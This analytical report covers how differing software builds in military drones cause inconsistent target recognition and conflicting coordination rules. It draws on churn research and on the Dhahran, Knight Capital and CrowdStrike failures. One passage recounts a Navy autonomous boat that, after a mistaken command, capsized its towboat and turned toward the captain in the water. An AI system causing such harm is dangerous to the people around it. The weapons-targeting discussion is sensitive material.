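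People also roll back updates by hand. A crew that finds the new model worse at spotting trucks in fog may reinstall the previous one from a memory card, and may well be right that it works better in fog. If nobody reports the change, the drone has drifted from its baseline. The rollback may also remove a security fix that came with the new model.

Unofficial firmware is harder to trace because it never appears in the maker's list of versions. Firmware is the software that runs a device's hardware, such as a drone's motors and radio. Anyone can modify a free autopilot such as ArduPilot, and a workshop may have good reasons to, perhaps to support a new camera or change what the drone does when it loses its signal. If two workshops make different changes but keep the official version number, their drones can show the same version while running different software. If many crews download modified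 firmware from one volunteer server, an intruder who takes over that server could alter all of their drones with a single file.

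## When a different version means different behaviour

Two drones with different software will usually behave alike. Both will recognise a tank in an open field at noon, so a commander who watched them only on easy targets would see no difference. They can differ on any object that at least one of them gets wrong, and an accuracy figure doesn't show which objects those are. A new model can therefore be better overall, as its makers say, and still be worse in fog, as a crew reports.

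Ordinary training does not preserve the old model's correct answers. It only reduces the average error, so a new model counts as an improvement if it fails on three cases the old one got right but succeeds on four the old one got wrong.

### Disagreement rates and negative flips

The disagreement rate of two models is the share of cases on which they give different answers. Accuracy figures put limits on it. Let $a$ be the old model's error rate, $b$ the new model's and $d$ their disagreement rate, and suppose every object has one correct label. Where both models are right, they agree, so they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, and that share is at most $a+b$. For the lower limit, suppose the old model makes more errors. Even if every object that defeats the new model also defeats the old one, there is still a share $a-b$ that only the old model gets wrong, and there the two disagree.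 The same argument works with the models swapped, so

$$|a-b| \;\le\; d \;\le\; a+b ,$$

though $d$ can never exceed 1.

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. If $n$ and $p$ are the rates of negative and positive flips, then

$$a-b = p-n .$$

An announcement that accuracy rose by one percentage point gives only $p-n$, the share of cases the update fixed minus the share it spoiled. The update may have fixed 1 per cent of cases and spoiled none, or fixed 10 per cent and spoiled 9 per cent.

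Suppose testers show builds 7 and 8 of the commander's drones the same 200 objects, and each build gets 5 per cent of them, or ten objects, wrong. The two builds could give different answers on anywhere from 0 to 20 objects.

| Errors the builds share | Objects on which they differ | Right in build 7, wrong in build 8 | Wrong in build 7, right in build 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 10, with the same wrong answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
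| 7, with the same wrong answers | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| none | 20 | 10 | 10 |

In every row, both builds score 95 per cent. If their errors were independent, the builds would differ on about 19 objects, close to the maximum. Real models usually share more errors than that, because some pictures are hard for any model.

A change from one wrong answer to another can matter in a weapon. If build 7 mistakes a bus for a wreck and build 8 mistakes it for an armoured carrier, both are wrong, but only build 8 may attack. A force that counted only negative flips would miss this change. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) treats such changes as benign, which is reasonable for sorting photographs but not for choosing targets.

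### Prediction churn

Companies that run consumer software face this problem because they often replace their models. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) calls the disagreement rate "churn" and defines it as the expected percentage of cases on which two models give different predictions. In the paper's example, replacing a model that is 90 per cent accurate with one that is 91 per cent accurate can produce churn of anything from 1 to 19 per cent.

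High churn also makes it harder to establish that the new model is better, because only the cases on which the models disagree count as evidence. With 1 per cent churn, the new model is right in all of these cases, and people need to label about ten of them to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. With 19 per cent churn, the new model is right in only 10 of every 19, and people need to label almost 1,000. A test on 200 objects is small by this measure. If builds 7 and 8 differed on six objects, build 8 would have to be right on all six to meet the same standard.

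Cormier and colleagues then tried to reduce churn, using three public datasets and three learning methods. The second model in each pair had 1,000 to 2,000 more training examples than the first and a few more input features. They altered the labels before training the second model. Where the first model had been right, they moved the label halfway towards that model's score, so a true label of 1 and a score of 0.6 gave a target of 0.8. Where the first model had been wrong, they kept the correct label but halved its strength. Churn fell in all nine combinations, generally by about 20 per cent and in one case by 46 per cent, while the second model's accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. On one dataset, however, accuracy dropped sharply at the settings that pulled the second model most strongly towards the first.

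More recent work tries to predict churn before anyone has trained the replacement model. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) examines how often models that would perform almost equally well on a task give different labels to the same object. If these models disagree about an object, its label could easily change at the next update.

### Negative flips in image recognition

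Churn matters more for weapons when the models interpret pictures. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured flips on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by comparing two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3 per cent accurate, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of the test pictures. Replacing one with the other would therefore introduce errors on about 5 per cent of the pictures and correct errors on about as many.

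Negative flips also occurred when accuracy improved greatly. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an early recognition network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152, 3 per cent of pictures went from right to wrong. Adding categories produced more negative flips. The researchers trained one model on 500 categories and another on 1,000, and tested both on pictures from the original 500. The error rate rose from 19.3 to 23.7 per cent, and 8 per cent of the pictures were negative flips. The same could happen when a force adds a new type of vehicle to a drone's target list, because the model then has more labels to confuse with the old ones.

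Their results also suggest which row of the table for builds 7 and 8 is most realistic. When they trained a smaller network twice, negative flips were about 30 per cent as common as they would have been with independent errors. At that rate, build 8 would lose about three of the 200 objects and gain about three. This is only a rough guide, since the figure comes from photographs and from models with much higher error rates.

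An update can spoil more than a model's accuracy on clean pictures. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to robustness, the ability to withstand inputs manipulated to cause an error. A new model may lose this ability on particular inputs, so a painted decoy that failed to fool build 7 might fool build 8.

### Equal in tests, different in use

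Testers usually draw test pictures from the same source as the training pictures. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this can hide differences between models. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on such a test but behave differently elsewhere. To look for this, they trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

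Fifty copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, had an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the original pictures did not reliably predict which copies would be most accurate on the pixelated ones.

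Disagreement rates also rose on unfamiliar pictures. ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 50.9 per cent of its pictures, compared with 24.5 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model called BiT, starting all copies from the same pre-trained weights and varying only the fine-tuning. Disagreement was lower but still rose, from 9.4 to 25.3 per cent.

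Their medical example is closer to the case of drones that carry the same recognition kit behind different cameras. They trained ten models to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, again varying only the random choices in fine-tuning. Performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two models had almost the same relation between score and actual frequency of disease on the four familiar camera types, but not on the fifth. In a drone, this would affect the threshold, because a score of 0.70 might mean a 70 per cent chance of a tank in one model and a 50 per cent chance in another. Testers who used only familiar cameras would not notice the difference.

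### What users have learned to expect

Even an update that improves a model can make the people who use it perform worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with an online game, also used in a fuller paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Paid players judged whether box-like objects were defective. For each object, an AI adviser recommended an answer, and the player either accepted it or chose to compute the correct answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The adviser was right 80 per cent of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that players could learn, such as failing on blue squares.

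After 75 of the 150 rounds, the experimenters replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85 per cent of the time. For one group, the new version's errors all fell within the old pattern, perhaps only on small blue squares, and the group's results improved. For another group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly. This group did worse than players would have done with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn the new pattern, though their results later stabilised.

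The payments show how large the effect could be. A player who knows exactly where the old Marvin fails accepts the other 80 per cent of recommendations and earns an average of $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$ cents per object. If the new errors are all inside the old pattern, the player can carry on as before and still earn 3.2 cents. In the worst case, all the new errors, 15 per cent of objects, are among those the player has learned to trust. The average is then

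$$0.65 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 0.2 \text{ cents}$$

until the player notices, even though Marvin is more accurate than before.

Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the notation used above, it is

$$C = 1-\frac{n}{1-a} .$$

Build 7 is right on 190 of the 200 objects. If build 8 gets three of those 190 wrong, its compatibility score is 187/190, or 98.4 per cent. The score was often much lower in experiments that compared models trained on 200 examples with newer models trained on 5,000, using data about repeat offending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Each new model did better on the performance measure used, but compatibility ranged from 76 per cent down to 40 per cent.

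Unlike a commander, players in the game learned the result of every decision immediately and could always get the right answer by giving up a possible reward. A commander may never find out what a drone attacked or why it turned away, so an outdated expectation could last much longer. However, a trained crew may know its equipment better than a casual player does.

Recent work suggests that users won't necessarily correct the error themselves. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier findings that users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse, and that merely notifying them of an update can help repair trust after failures. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, adds that users generally cannot tell why a new version answers differently from the old one, a problem he calls update opacity. A doctor who sees two similar patients, one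 before an update and one after, may get different diagnoses from the system and be unable to tell whether the change is an improvement. People also change their minds, as Hatherley acknowledges, but a doctor can ask a colleague to explain why.

### Keeping a new model close to the old one

Engineers can train a new model to preserve the old one's correct answers. The simplest method adds a penalty for new errors. If $L$ is the usual measure of error, the new model minimises

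$$L + \lambda \, D ,$$

where $D$ measures the new model's error only on examples that the old model got right, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Bansal and colleagues found that this could make an update noticeably more compatible with little loss of performance, although high compatibility came at a greater cost. Yan and colleagues tried essentially the same penalty on image networks, with worse results. On ImageNet it reduced negative flips only slightly, and on a collection of wildlife photographs it increased them from 7.8 to 11.1 per cent. The difference may come from the models, since Bansal and colleagues used much smaller ones on tables of data.

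Distillation, in which the new model learns to reproduce the old model's scores as well as the correct labels, worked better. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) proved that this is equivalent to training with an explicit limit on churn. But copying the old model everywhere also preserves its mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore used focal distillation, which gives extra weight to copying the old model where it had been right. They also tried an ensemble, which averages the outputs of 16 separately trained networks. In the comparison below, the ensemble replaced another ensemble with an error rate of 26.1 per cent. In all other cases, the old model's error rate was 30.2 per cent.

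| How Yan and colleagues trained the new model | Error rate | Negative flips | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 30.3% | 6.4% | 12 million |
| penalty for new errors | 29.3% | 5.7% | 12 million |
| backward-compatible training | 29.7% | 6.4% | 12 million |
| focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 12 million |
| ensemble of 16 networks | 26.0% | 1.7% | 187 million |

Backward-compatible training hardly changed the number of flips because it has a different purpose. *RAGFlip* (2026) explains that this training keeps a new model's internal descriptions of pictures comparable with the old model's, so that a company doesn't have to reprocess its stored collection. A drone that compares its camera view with stored descriptions of terrain could benefit in the same way. But "compatible" in a supplier's release notes may mean only that the new model works with old data, and a crew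 could easily think it means the drone will behave as before.

In the table, focal distillation adds almost no errors overall, but the old and new models there had the same design and training data. When Yan and colleagues combined a larger network with more training data, ordinary training cut the error rate to 23.8 per cent, with 3.6 per cent negative flips. One version of focal distillation reduced the flips to 2.3 per cent but left the error rate at 28.6 per cent. Per 10,000 pictures, that is about 120 fewer negative flips but about 475 more errors overall. This would be a poor choice if the old model was failing badly against new camouflage, but it might be worthwhile if crews rely heavily on a few things the old model does well.

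Ensembles avoid the loss of accuracy, but running 16 networks on a small drone's computer is unlikely to be practical. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) describes codistillation, which gets a similar benefit by training copies together so that each learns from the others' outputs. It cut churn between retrained models by 35 per cent, and running the resulting model takes no extra computing. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* develops another approach, which keeps both the old and the new model and uses their confidence to choose between them. The drone would then have to store and run two models, and its baseline would have to include both, along with the rule for choosing.

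*RAGFlip* describes a 2024 method by Schumann and colleagues that reduces negative flips by interpolating between the old and new weights. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) proposes another change to training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes training a model to decline questions it cannot answer, while limiting how many formerly correct answers it gives up. A drone that declined to decide could return the decision to its pilot, but not if jamming had cut the link.

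Some churn will remain whichever method engineers use. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) notes that many of the factors that cause churn are also crucial to a network's performance. It also shows that two models are less likely to disagree on a picture when both are confident. However, low confidence is only a partial warning. Yan and colleagues found that negative flips tended to have high estimated uncertainty, but so did many pictures that did not flip.

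### Separate sites, detectors and weapons

Local retraining makes models differ between sites as well as between old and new versions. Hatherley describes the civilian equivalent, in which two hospitals update the same diagnostic system on their own patients and a doctor who works at both gets different answers for similar cases. He argues that this is likely but does not measure it. In the closest measurements, copies of BiT fine-tuned from the same weights on the same data disagreed on a quarter of ObjectNet pictures. Yan and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned directly from the old model's weights still got some cases wrong that the old model had got right, which are called negative flips. Models retrained on different footage at each site would probably diverge further.

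Headquarters can limit the difference between sites by comparing each site's model with the shared one. If models $f$ and $h$ disagree on a picture, at least one of them must disagree with the shared model $g$, so

$$d(f,h) \le d(f,g)+d(g,h) .$$

Suppose every site must agree with the shared model on at least 98 per cent of a common set of pictures. Any two sites can then differ on at most 4 per cent of that set. They may differ more on other pictures, and a site that has learned to recognise a new decoy may fall below 98 per cent for a good reason. Small changes can also add up, so ten successive updates that each change 2 per cent of answers could change up to 20 per cent in total.

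These experiments come from civilian settings, and the image experiments tested classifiers, which assign a label to a whole picture. A drone normally uses a detector, which also has to find the object, so two detectors can differ in more ways. One may miss a truck, draw its outline around the wrong part, or give it a score of 0.69 when the threshold is 0.70. Video can reduce these differences, because a drone records the same truck in many frames and can ignore a mistake in one. This helps less if the model fails on every frame, as it might with an unfamiliar vehicle in fog. The bounds on disagreement apply wherever there is a correct label, including in weapons, but the percentages measured on photographs may not apply to them.

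### What a version number tells a user

If a version number refers to exactly one set of files, the commander can use it to find which test results apply to a drone. A higher number means only that the build is newer. The new build may fail in cases the old one handled, and the commander can't tell from the number how many such cases there are or whether they involve the vehicles and weather expected that day.

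Release notes could supply some of this. Hatherley considers "update cards" that describe each change to users, but doubts that anyone could maintain them for a system that changes every other day, and thinks they may be too general to help with a particular decision. Counts of flips by target and conditions would be more specific, and software could produce them from a labelled test set. A useful entry might read, "Trucks in fog: build 7 found 54 of 60, build 8 found 51, including 2 that build 7 missed." This shows that build 8 missed five trucks that build 7 found, although the total fell by only three.

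A field site can also compare two builds on its own recent footage before anyone labels it, because measuring disagreement does not require correct answers. Staff then need to check only the frames on which the builds differ. If the builds differ on 60 frames out of 2,000, one person could check them in an hour at one a minute. Staff would not find errors that both builds share this way, so the site would still need some labelled pictures to find them.

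## What happens when units with different software act together

Comparing two builds on recorded footage shows how each would behave alone. But commanders often send drones out together, and then a difference in software can also change what the group does. *Lessons in Learning* (2025), a study by Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), begins with a fictional example set in 2035. A surveillance drone over eastern Europe spots what looks like a tank hidden among trees, and a nearby commander sends two loitering munitions to check it and strike. One classifies the vehicle as an enemy tank, and the other classifies it, with high certainty, as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents any human from settling the matter, the batteries are running low, and the vehicle is about to move.

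Wallin's munitions come from two manufacturers, but two software builds from one manufacturer could disagree in the same way, since equally accurate models often fail on different objects. He considers several solutions without choosing one. The munitions could defer to the surveillance drone, which may have better sensors. Any doubt about the target could cancel the strike, or each munition could follow its own logic.

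Probability theory helps a little. Suppose the surveillance drone's report makes a tank four times as likely as a carrier. Each munition's output then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the munition gives that output for a tank than for a carrier:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times L_1 \times L_2 .$$

If one munition's output is 19 times as common for tanks as for carriers, and the other's is 19 times as common for carriers as for tanks, then $L_1 = 19$ and $L_2 = 1/19$. These cancel, leaving the surveillance report's odds of four to one, or an 80 per cent chance of a tank. But the calculation works only if the munitions make their errors independently and someone has measured both ratios, which is unlikely for a model that a workshop retrained last week. It also doesn't settle whether an 80 per cent chance of a tank justifies a 20 per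 cent chance of killing friendly soldiers. Someone has to decide that before launch, and may have to answer for it in law.

### Disagreement, incompatible rules and false expectations

Wallin's munitions form conflicting pictures of the world. Drones that detect all the same things can also fail because their rules for acting together are incompatible. Even if every drone works as designed, the commander may wrongly assume that what is true of one is true of another.

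Incompatible rules are easy to produce by accident. Suppose drones A and B both recognise a tank that one munition can destroy. Under build 7, the nearer drone attacks. Under build 8, the drone with less battery attacks, since it will have to land soon anyway. Either rule sends exactly one drone if both drones follow it. But if A runs build 7 and B runs build 8, both attack when A is nearer and B has less battery, and neither attacks when B is nearer and A has less battery.

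| Nearer drone | Drone with less battery | A (build 7) | B (build 8) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | attacks | holds back | one attack |
| B | B | holds back | attacks | one attack |
| A | B | attacks | attacks | two attacks |
| B | A | holds back | holds back | no attack |

The mixed pair works in half of the cases, so a short trial could easily miss the fault. Better communication would not fix it, because both drones may already have perfect data about each other's position and battery level.

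For this reason, CNAS recommends that the Department of Defense explore behavioural standards. Existing technical standards mostly cover how machines exchange messages. A behavioural standard would specify how machines behave in a shared space, such as how they keep out of each other's path and line of fire, much like the procedures human operators learn in training. People can also improvise when their procedures differ, but autonomous systems need to be programmed in advance to coordinate, even across vendors (CNAS, 2025). CNA's *Insights for the Third Offset*, an earlier American defence study, warned that making autonomous systems work together could be harder than it had been for other networked equipment.

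Even if a standard made both drones apply the same rule, they could still classify the same vehicle differently. If one "friendly" classification cancelled any strike, Wallin's munitions would both turn away, whatever the vehicle was. An enemy who learned of this rule could protect a tank from both munitions by painting it to fool the weaker of the two models. Standards also change, and if a new edition replaced distance with battery charge as the deciding factor, a fleet halfway through the update would behave like the mixed pair in the table.

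Differences in software can give a commander false expectations even if the drones never meet. A commander who watches one drone turn away from a bus on Monday may send another of the same type over a busy road on Tuesday, expecting it to do the same. If only Monday's drone had the retrained model, its behavior is not a reliable guide to what Tuesday's drone will do.

Several real accidents had causes like these, though none involved a learning weapon. They involved an air-defence missile with hand-written software, a share-trading system and an unarmed boat, so they provide evidence about how people manage versions, warnings and modes, but little evidence about trained models.

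### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's auditors, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

The computer counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To predict where a Scud would appear next, it had to convert that count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, and the computer could store only 24 bits of it. GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.0000000954 seconds per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, this came to

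$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.0000000954 \approx 0.343 \text{ seconds}.$$

A Scud travels several hundred metres in that time. The radar followed a target by processing only the small area where it predicted the target would be, called the range gate, so a timing error moved the gate away from the missile.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
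| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the gate had shifted by 50 per cent and the system could no longer track a Scud. Alpha Battery, which was protecting the Dhahran air base, had been running for more than 100 hours. Patriot's designers had expected it to face aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours, but in the Gulf, batteries stayed in place to guard airfields and cities.

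The Army had received a warning two weeks earlier, on 11 February, when the Patriot project office in Alabama learned from Israeli data that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of running. The data came from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The project office corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February it told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming.

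The message did not give a number of hours. Since the shift grew in proportion to running time, the Israeli figure was enough to calculate one:

$$20\% \times \frac{20 \text{ hours}}{8 \text{ hours}} = 50\% .$$

Army officials had not done this calculation because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose targets. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so telling crews to restart every few hours would probably have prevented the failure. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

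Engineers, rather than a commander, wrongly expected Alpha Battery to perform like batteries that ran for only a few hours at a time. GAO does not blame a mismatch between neighbouring batteries, so Dhahran is weak evidence about mixed groups. It is better evidence that a list of versions is not enough. Such a list would have shown that Alpha Battery lacked the correction, but the crew also needed to know what the old version could no longer do after 20 hours. Two batteries with the same old software would have behaved differently if one had restarted that morning. The clock count is part of a battery's operating state, not its configuration, so a perfect record of every battery's configuration would not have shown which one was in danger.

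### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because one of eight computers had old software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the failure in detail, although Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The eight servers split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had written new code for a trading programme that would start on 1 August. Orders for the programme carried a yes-or-no flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and signalled Power Peg to stop, and did not test Power Peg again.

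From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required it. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades.

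In this case, the servers had incompatible rules and interpreted the same message differently, although their information about the market did not conflict.

Knight's staff then made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, while trading continued. Orders were still arriving with the flag set, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. If the orders were spread evenly, the share reaching faulty code rose from one eighth to 100%. The servers all ran the same version again, but it was the wrong one. Reverting to an older version is safe only if that version still works with the messages that other equipment is now sending.

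The same thing could happen to drones if a new ground station used command code 4 for "return to base" and build 7 still interpreted it as "resume search". A crew that had trouble with build 8 might reinstall build 7 everywhere and spread the fault. Designers can reduce this risk by never reusing a code and putting a version number in every message, so that a drone running an old build rejects commands it might misinterpret.

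Knight also had a warning before the market opened that morning. Starting at about 8:01, its system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and averted the loss.

### A drone boat under tow

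On 23 June 2025, an unmanned boat in a US Navy test capsized the support boat towing it out of a California harbour. DefenseScoop's original report, *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, quotes a Navy spokesperson who said that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the unmanned boat's engine. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault was responsible.

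Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a fuller account, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The Navy was testing one type of boat with autonomy software from two companies, L3Harris and Anduril. The software was supposed to stay off until the boats were well out to sea. Investigators found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled the safety lock on a boat with L3Harris's software. The boat entered autonomous mode, which required it to stay 80 metres from all other objects. A boat on a shorter towline cannot do that. The boat sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat, which capsized and threw its captain into the water. The boat then headed back towards him, for reasons that remain unclear, until another captain put his vessel between them.

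In August 2025, David Jeans of Reuters described a second accident, a few weeks after the first. One drone boat stalled during a test, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a boat from a rival manufacturer struck its side and vaulted over its deck. An anonymous source with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. This account is consistent with incompatible rules, but too general to show exactly what went wrong.

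These accounts do not establish what the towboat captain knew about the autonomous mode. But the boats later received a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. The display suggests that people nearby had found it hard to tell which mode a boat was in. If the captain believed he was towing an inert hull, he was mistaken, even though the boat was following its software correctly, at least at first. A launch crew could make the same mistake with a loitering munition that looks like the one they handled the day before but runs different software.

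### The case against a uniform fleet

Running the same software on every unit, as Knight's loss might suggest, gives every unit the same flaws. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its Falcon software. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Computers with Falcon version 7.11 or later that received the update in those 78 minutes were at risk of crashing. Macs, Linux machines and computers that had not connected during that time were not affected.

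CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a small mismatch: the update called for a comparison of 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. Tests and earlier updates had used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program had not needed the missing value until the July update. The program then read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. Withdrawing the file protected computers that connected later, but it was 29 July, ten days after the update, before CrowdStrike could report that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were online again.

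CrowdStrike's customers could keep their machines different by holding some of them one or two versions behind the latest program. But the faulty file was configuration data, separate from both the program and CrowdStrike's trained models, and the company sent it out without a staged rollout. Varying one part of a configuration does not protect against a bad change in another. A commander's drones could run three different models and still fail together after receiving the same faulty target list.

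A simple calculation shows the benefits and limits of mixing software builds. Suppose a commander divides twelve drones equally among several builds, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw.

| Builds in use | Chance that no drone has a flaw | Chance that every drone has one | Average number with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.25% | 0.6 |
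| 3 | 86% | 0.01% | 0.6 |
| 12 | 54% | almost 0 | 0.6 |

Using more software builds makes total failure much less likely and partial failure more likely, but does not change the average number of drones that fail. A commander who needs at least six working drones should prefer two builds to one. But if a flaw might cause a drone to attack an ambulance, and one such attack is nearly as bad as several, a single build is the better choice.

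The benefit is smaller when builds share code or training data, as they usually do. If flaws in shared parts account for four of the five percentage points, the chance that two builds are both flawed is about 4 per cent, only slightly below the 5 per cent for one build. Differences between builds matter more against an enemy, who can capture a drone from a uniform fleet and try decoys on it until one works. That decoy will probably fool the rest of the fleet.

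Differences in software can also reveal an error. If the vehicle in Wallin's scenario is a friendly carrier, two munitions with the same software and a similar view might both have classified it as a tank and attacked it. The disagreement between the munitions is hard to resolve, but it is also the only sign that something may be wrong.

### Staged release

Forces can make deliberate use of differences between units by releasing an update in stages. CrowdStrike adopted this method for its data updates after the crash. A new file goes first to a small "canary" group and then, if nothing goes wrong, to successively larger groups called rings. After each expansion, the company waits and collects data on the effects, and it can reverse the update if problems appear. The machines have different configurations during the release, but the difference is intentional and recorded.

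The method works best for obvious flaws. If a flaw appears in a fraction $f$ of encounters, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent encounters is

$$1-(1-f)^n .$$

The faulty CrowdStrike update would have crashed almost any suitable test computer, so a single canary would probably have caught it. A model that mistakes one truck in 200 for a tank is much harder to catch. Testers would need about 600 encounters with trucks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once. Two canary drones with ten encounters each per day would take a month, and a headquarters that issued a build every three days would have released ten more by then. Somebody must also recognise the error, which is difficult if jamming prevents the drones from sending back pictures.

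The canaries must also face the conditions that could make the new build fail. Knight had released its code in stages, but the trading programme did not begin until 1 August, so Knight could learn little from the earlier stages about how its servers would handle the programme's orders. Likewise, drones in a quiet sector may run a new build for weeks without meeting the decoys that defeat it.

A force that updates its drones in stages also has to choose whether to split each group or update whole groups at a time. If two of a commander's twelve drones receive build 8, the crew can compare it directly with build 7, but the drones in the group may then follow incompatible rules. If all twelve receive build 8 while another commander's drones keep build 7, each group is uniform and the fleet is still mixed, but one commander could lose every drone to the same flaw. For drones that coordinate,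 updating whole groups seems safer, provided another group can take over the task.

### Where a known difference still does harm

Knowing that units differ is not always enough to make the difference harmless, though staged release might suggest it is. Such knowledge could have prevented Knight's loss, since staff who knew about the eighth server could have updated it before the market opened. But the commander in Wallin's scenario sends two munitions from different manufacturers because nothing else is available. Knowing that they differ does not reveal which one is right about the vehicle, and jamming prevents anyone from intervening once they disagree.

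Dhahran is another counterexample. The project office knew about the fault and knew that the correction was still on its way to users. But it had not worked out how many hours the system could run before the fault became a problem, so the crew had little reason to restart the system. Knowledge of a difference prevents harm only if it reaches someone who understands the difference's effect and can still act.

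It also takes work to learn what the differences do. With $k$ builds, testers have

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

pairs to check for incompatible rules. Three builds make three pairs, and twelve make 66. The 81 configurations that are possible with three versions each of four parts make 3,240. Even a complete set of these tests could miss a fault that appears only when three or more different builds meet.

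A commander can avoid many of these problems by sending out only drones with the same build, or by giving each build its own area. Either choice leaves fewer drones available for any one task. Of the commander's eight drones in radio contact, only four report build 8. If a task needs six drones that coordinate closely, the commander must wait for updates, accept a mixed group or attempt the task with four.

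## How to establish which software a unit carries

Of the commander's eight drones in contact, four report build 8, but that count relies on what each drone's software puts in its messages. A drone left with old target data after a failed installation might still report build 8. The commander has four kinds of evidence about a drone's software. A maintenance record shows what somebody wrote down, and the drone's own report shows which version label it holds. An attestation shows which files were found in the drone by protected hardware or code. A test of behaviour shows what the drone does in the cases tried, regardless of which files it holds.

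### Records and version reports

A commander who relies on a maintenance record has to trust the technician who did the work and everyone who has handled the drone since. At Knight Capital, a technician failed to update one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. A correct record can also become wrong later, for example if a crew reinstalls build 7 from a memory card and tells nobody. But only the record can show who changed a drone and why, and the commander can consult it while the drone is away.

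A drone's report of its own software version can reveal failed installations and unrecorded swaps, provided the version label changed along with the files. But the commander has to trust the software that sends the report. A sound program will keep sending "build 7" after retraining if the label is written into the code, and a tampered program can send any label its author chooses. Signing the report does not solve this if the same program controls the signing key, because the signature then proves only which drone sent the report.

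Carmakers have strengthened both kinds of evidence. A modern car contains dozens of small computers from different suppliers, much as a drone may combine an autopilot with a separate recognition computer. Under Uptane, an open standard for updating vehicle software, each computer signs a report of the name, length and fingerprint of its installed file. A main computer collects these reports into a vehicle version manifest and sends it to a server called the Director, which chooses the files that car should install next. A second server holds a signed list of every file the maker has released, and the main computer accepts a file only if the details from both servers match. An intruder who took over only the Director could assign the car the wrong released file but could not add a malicious one.

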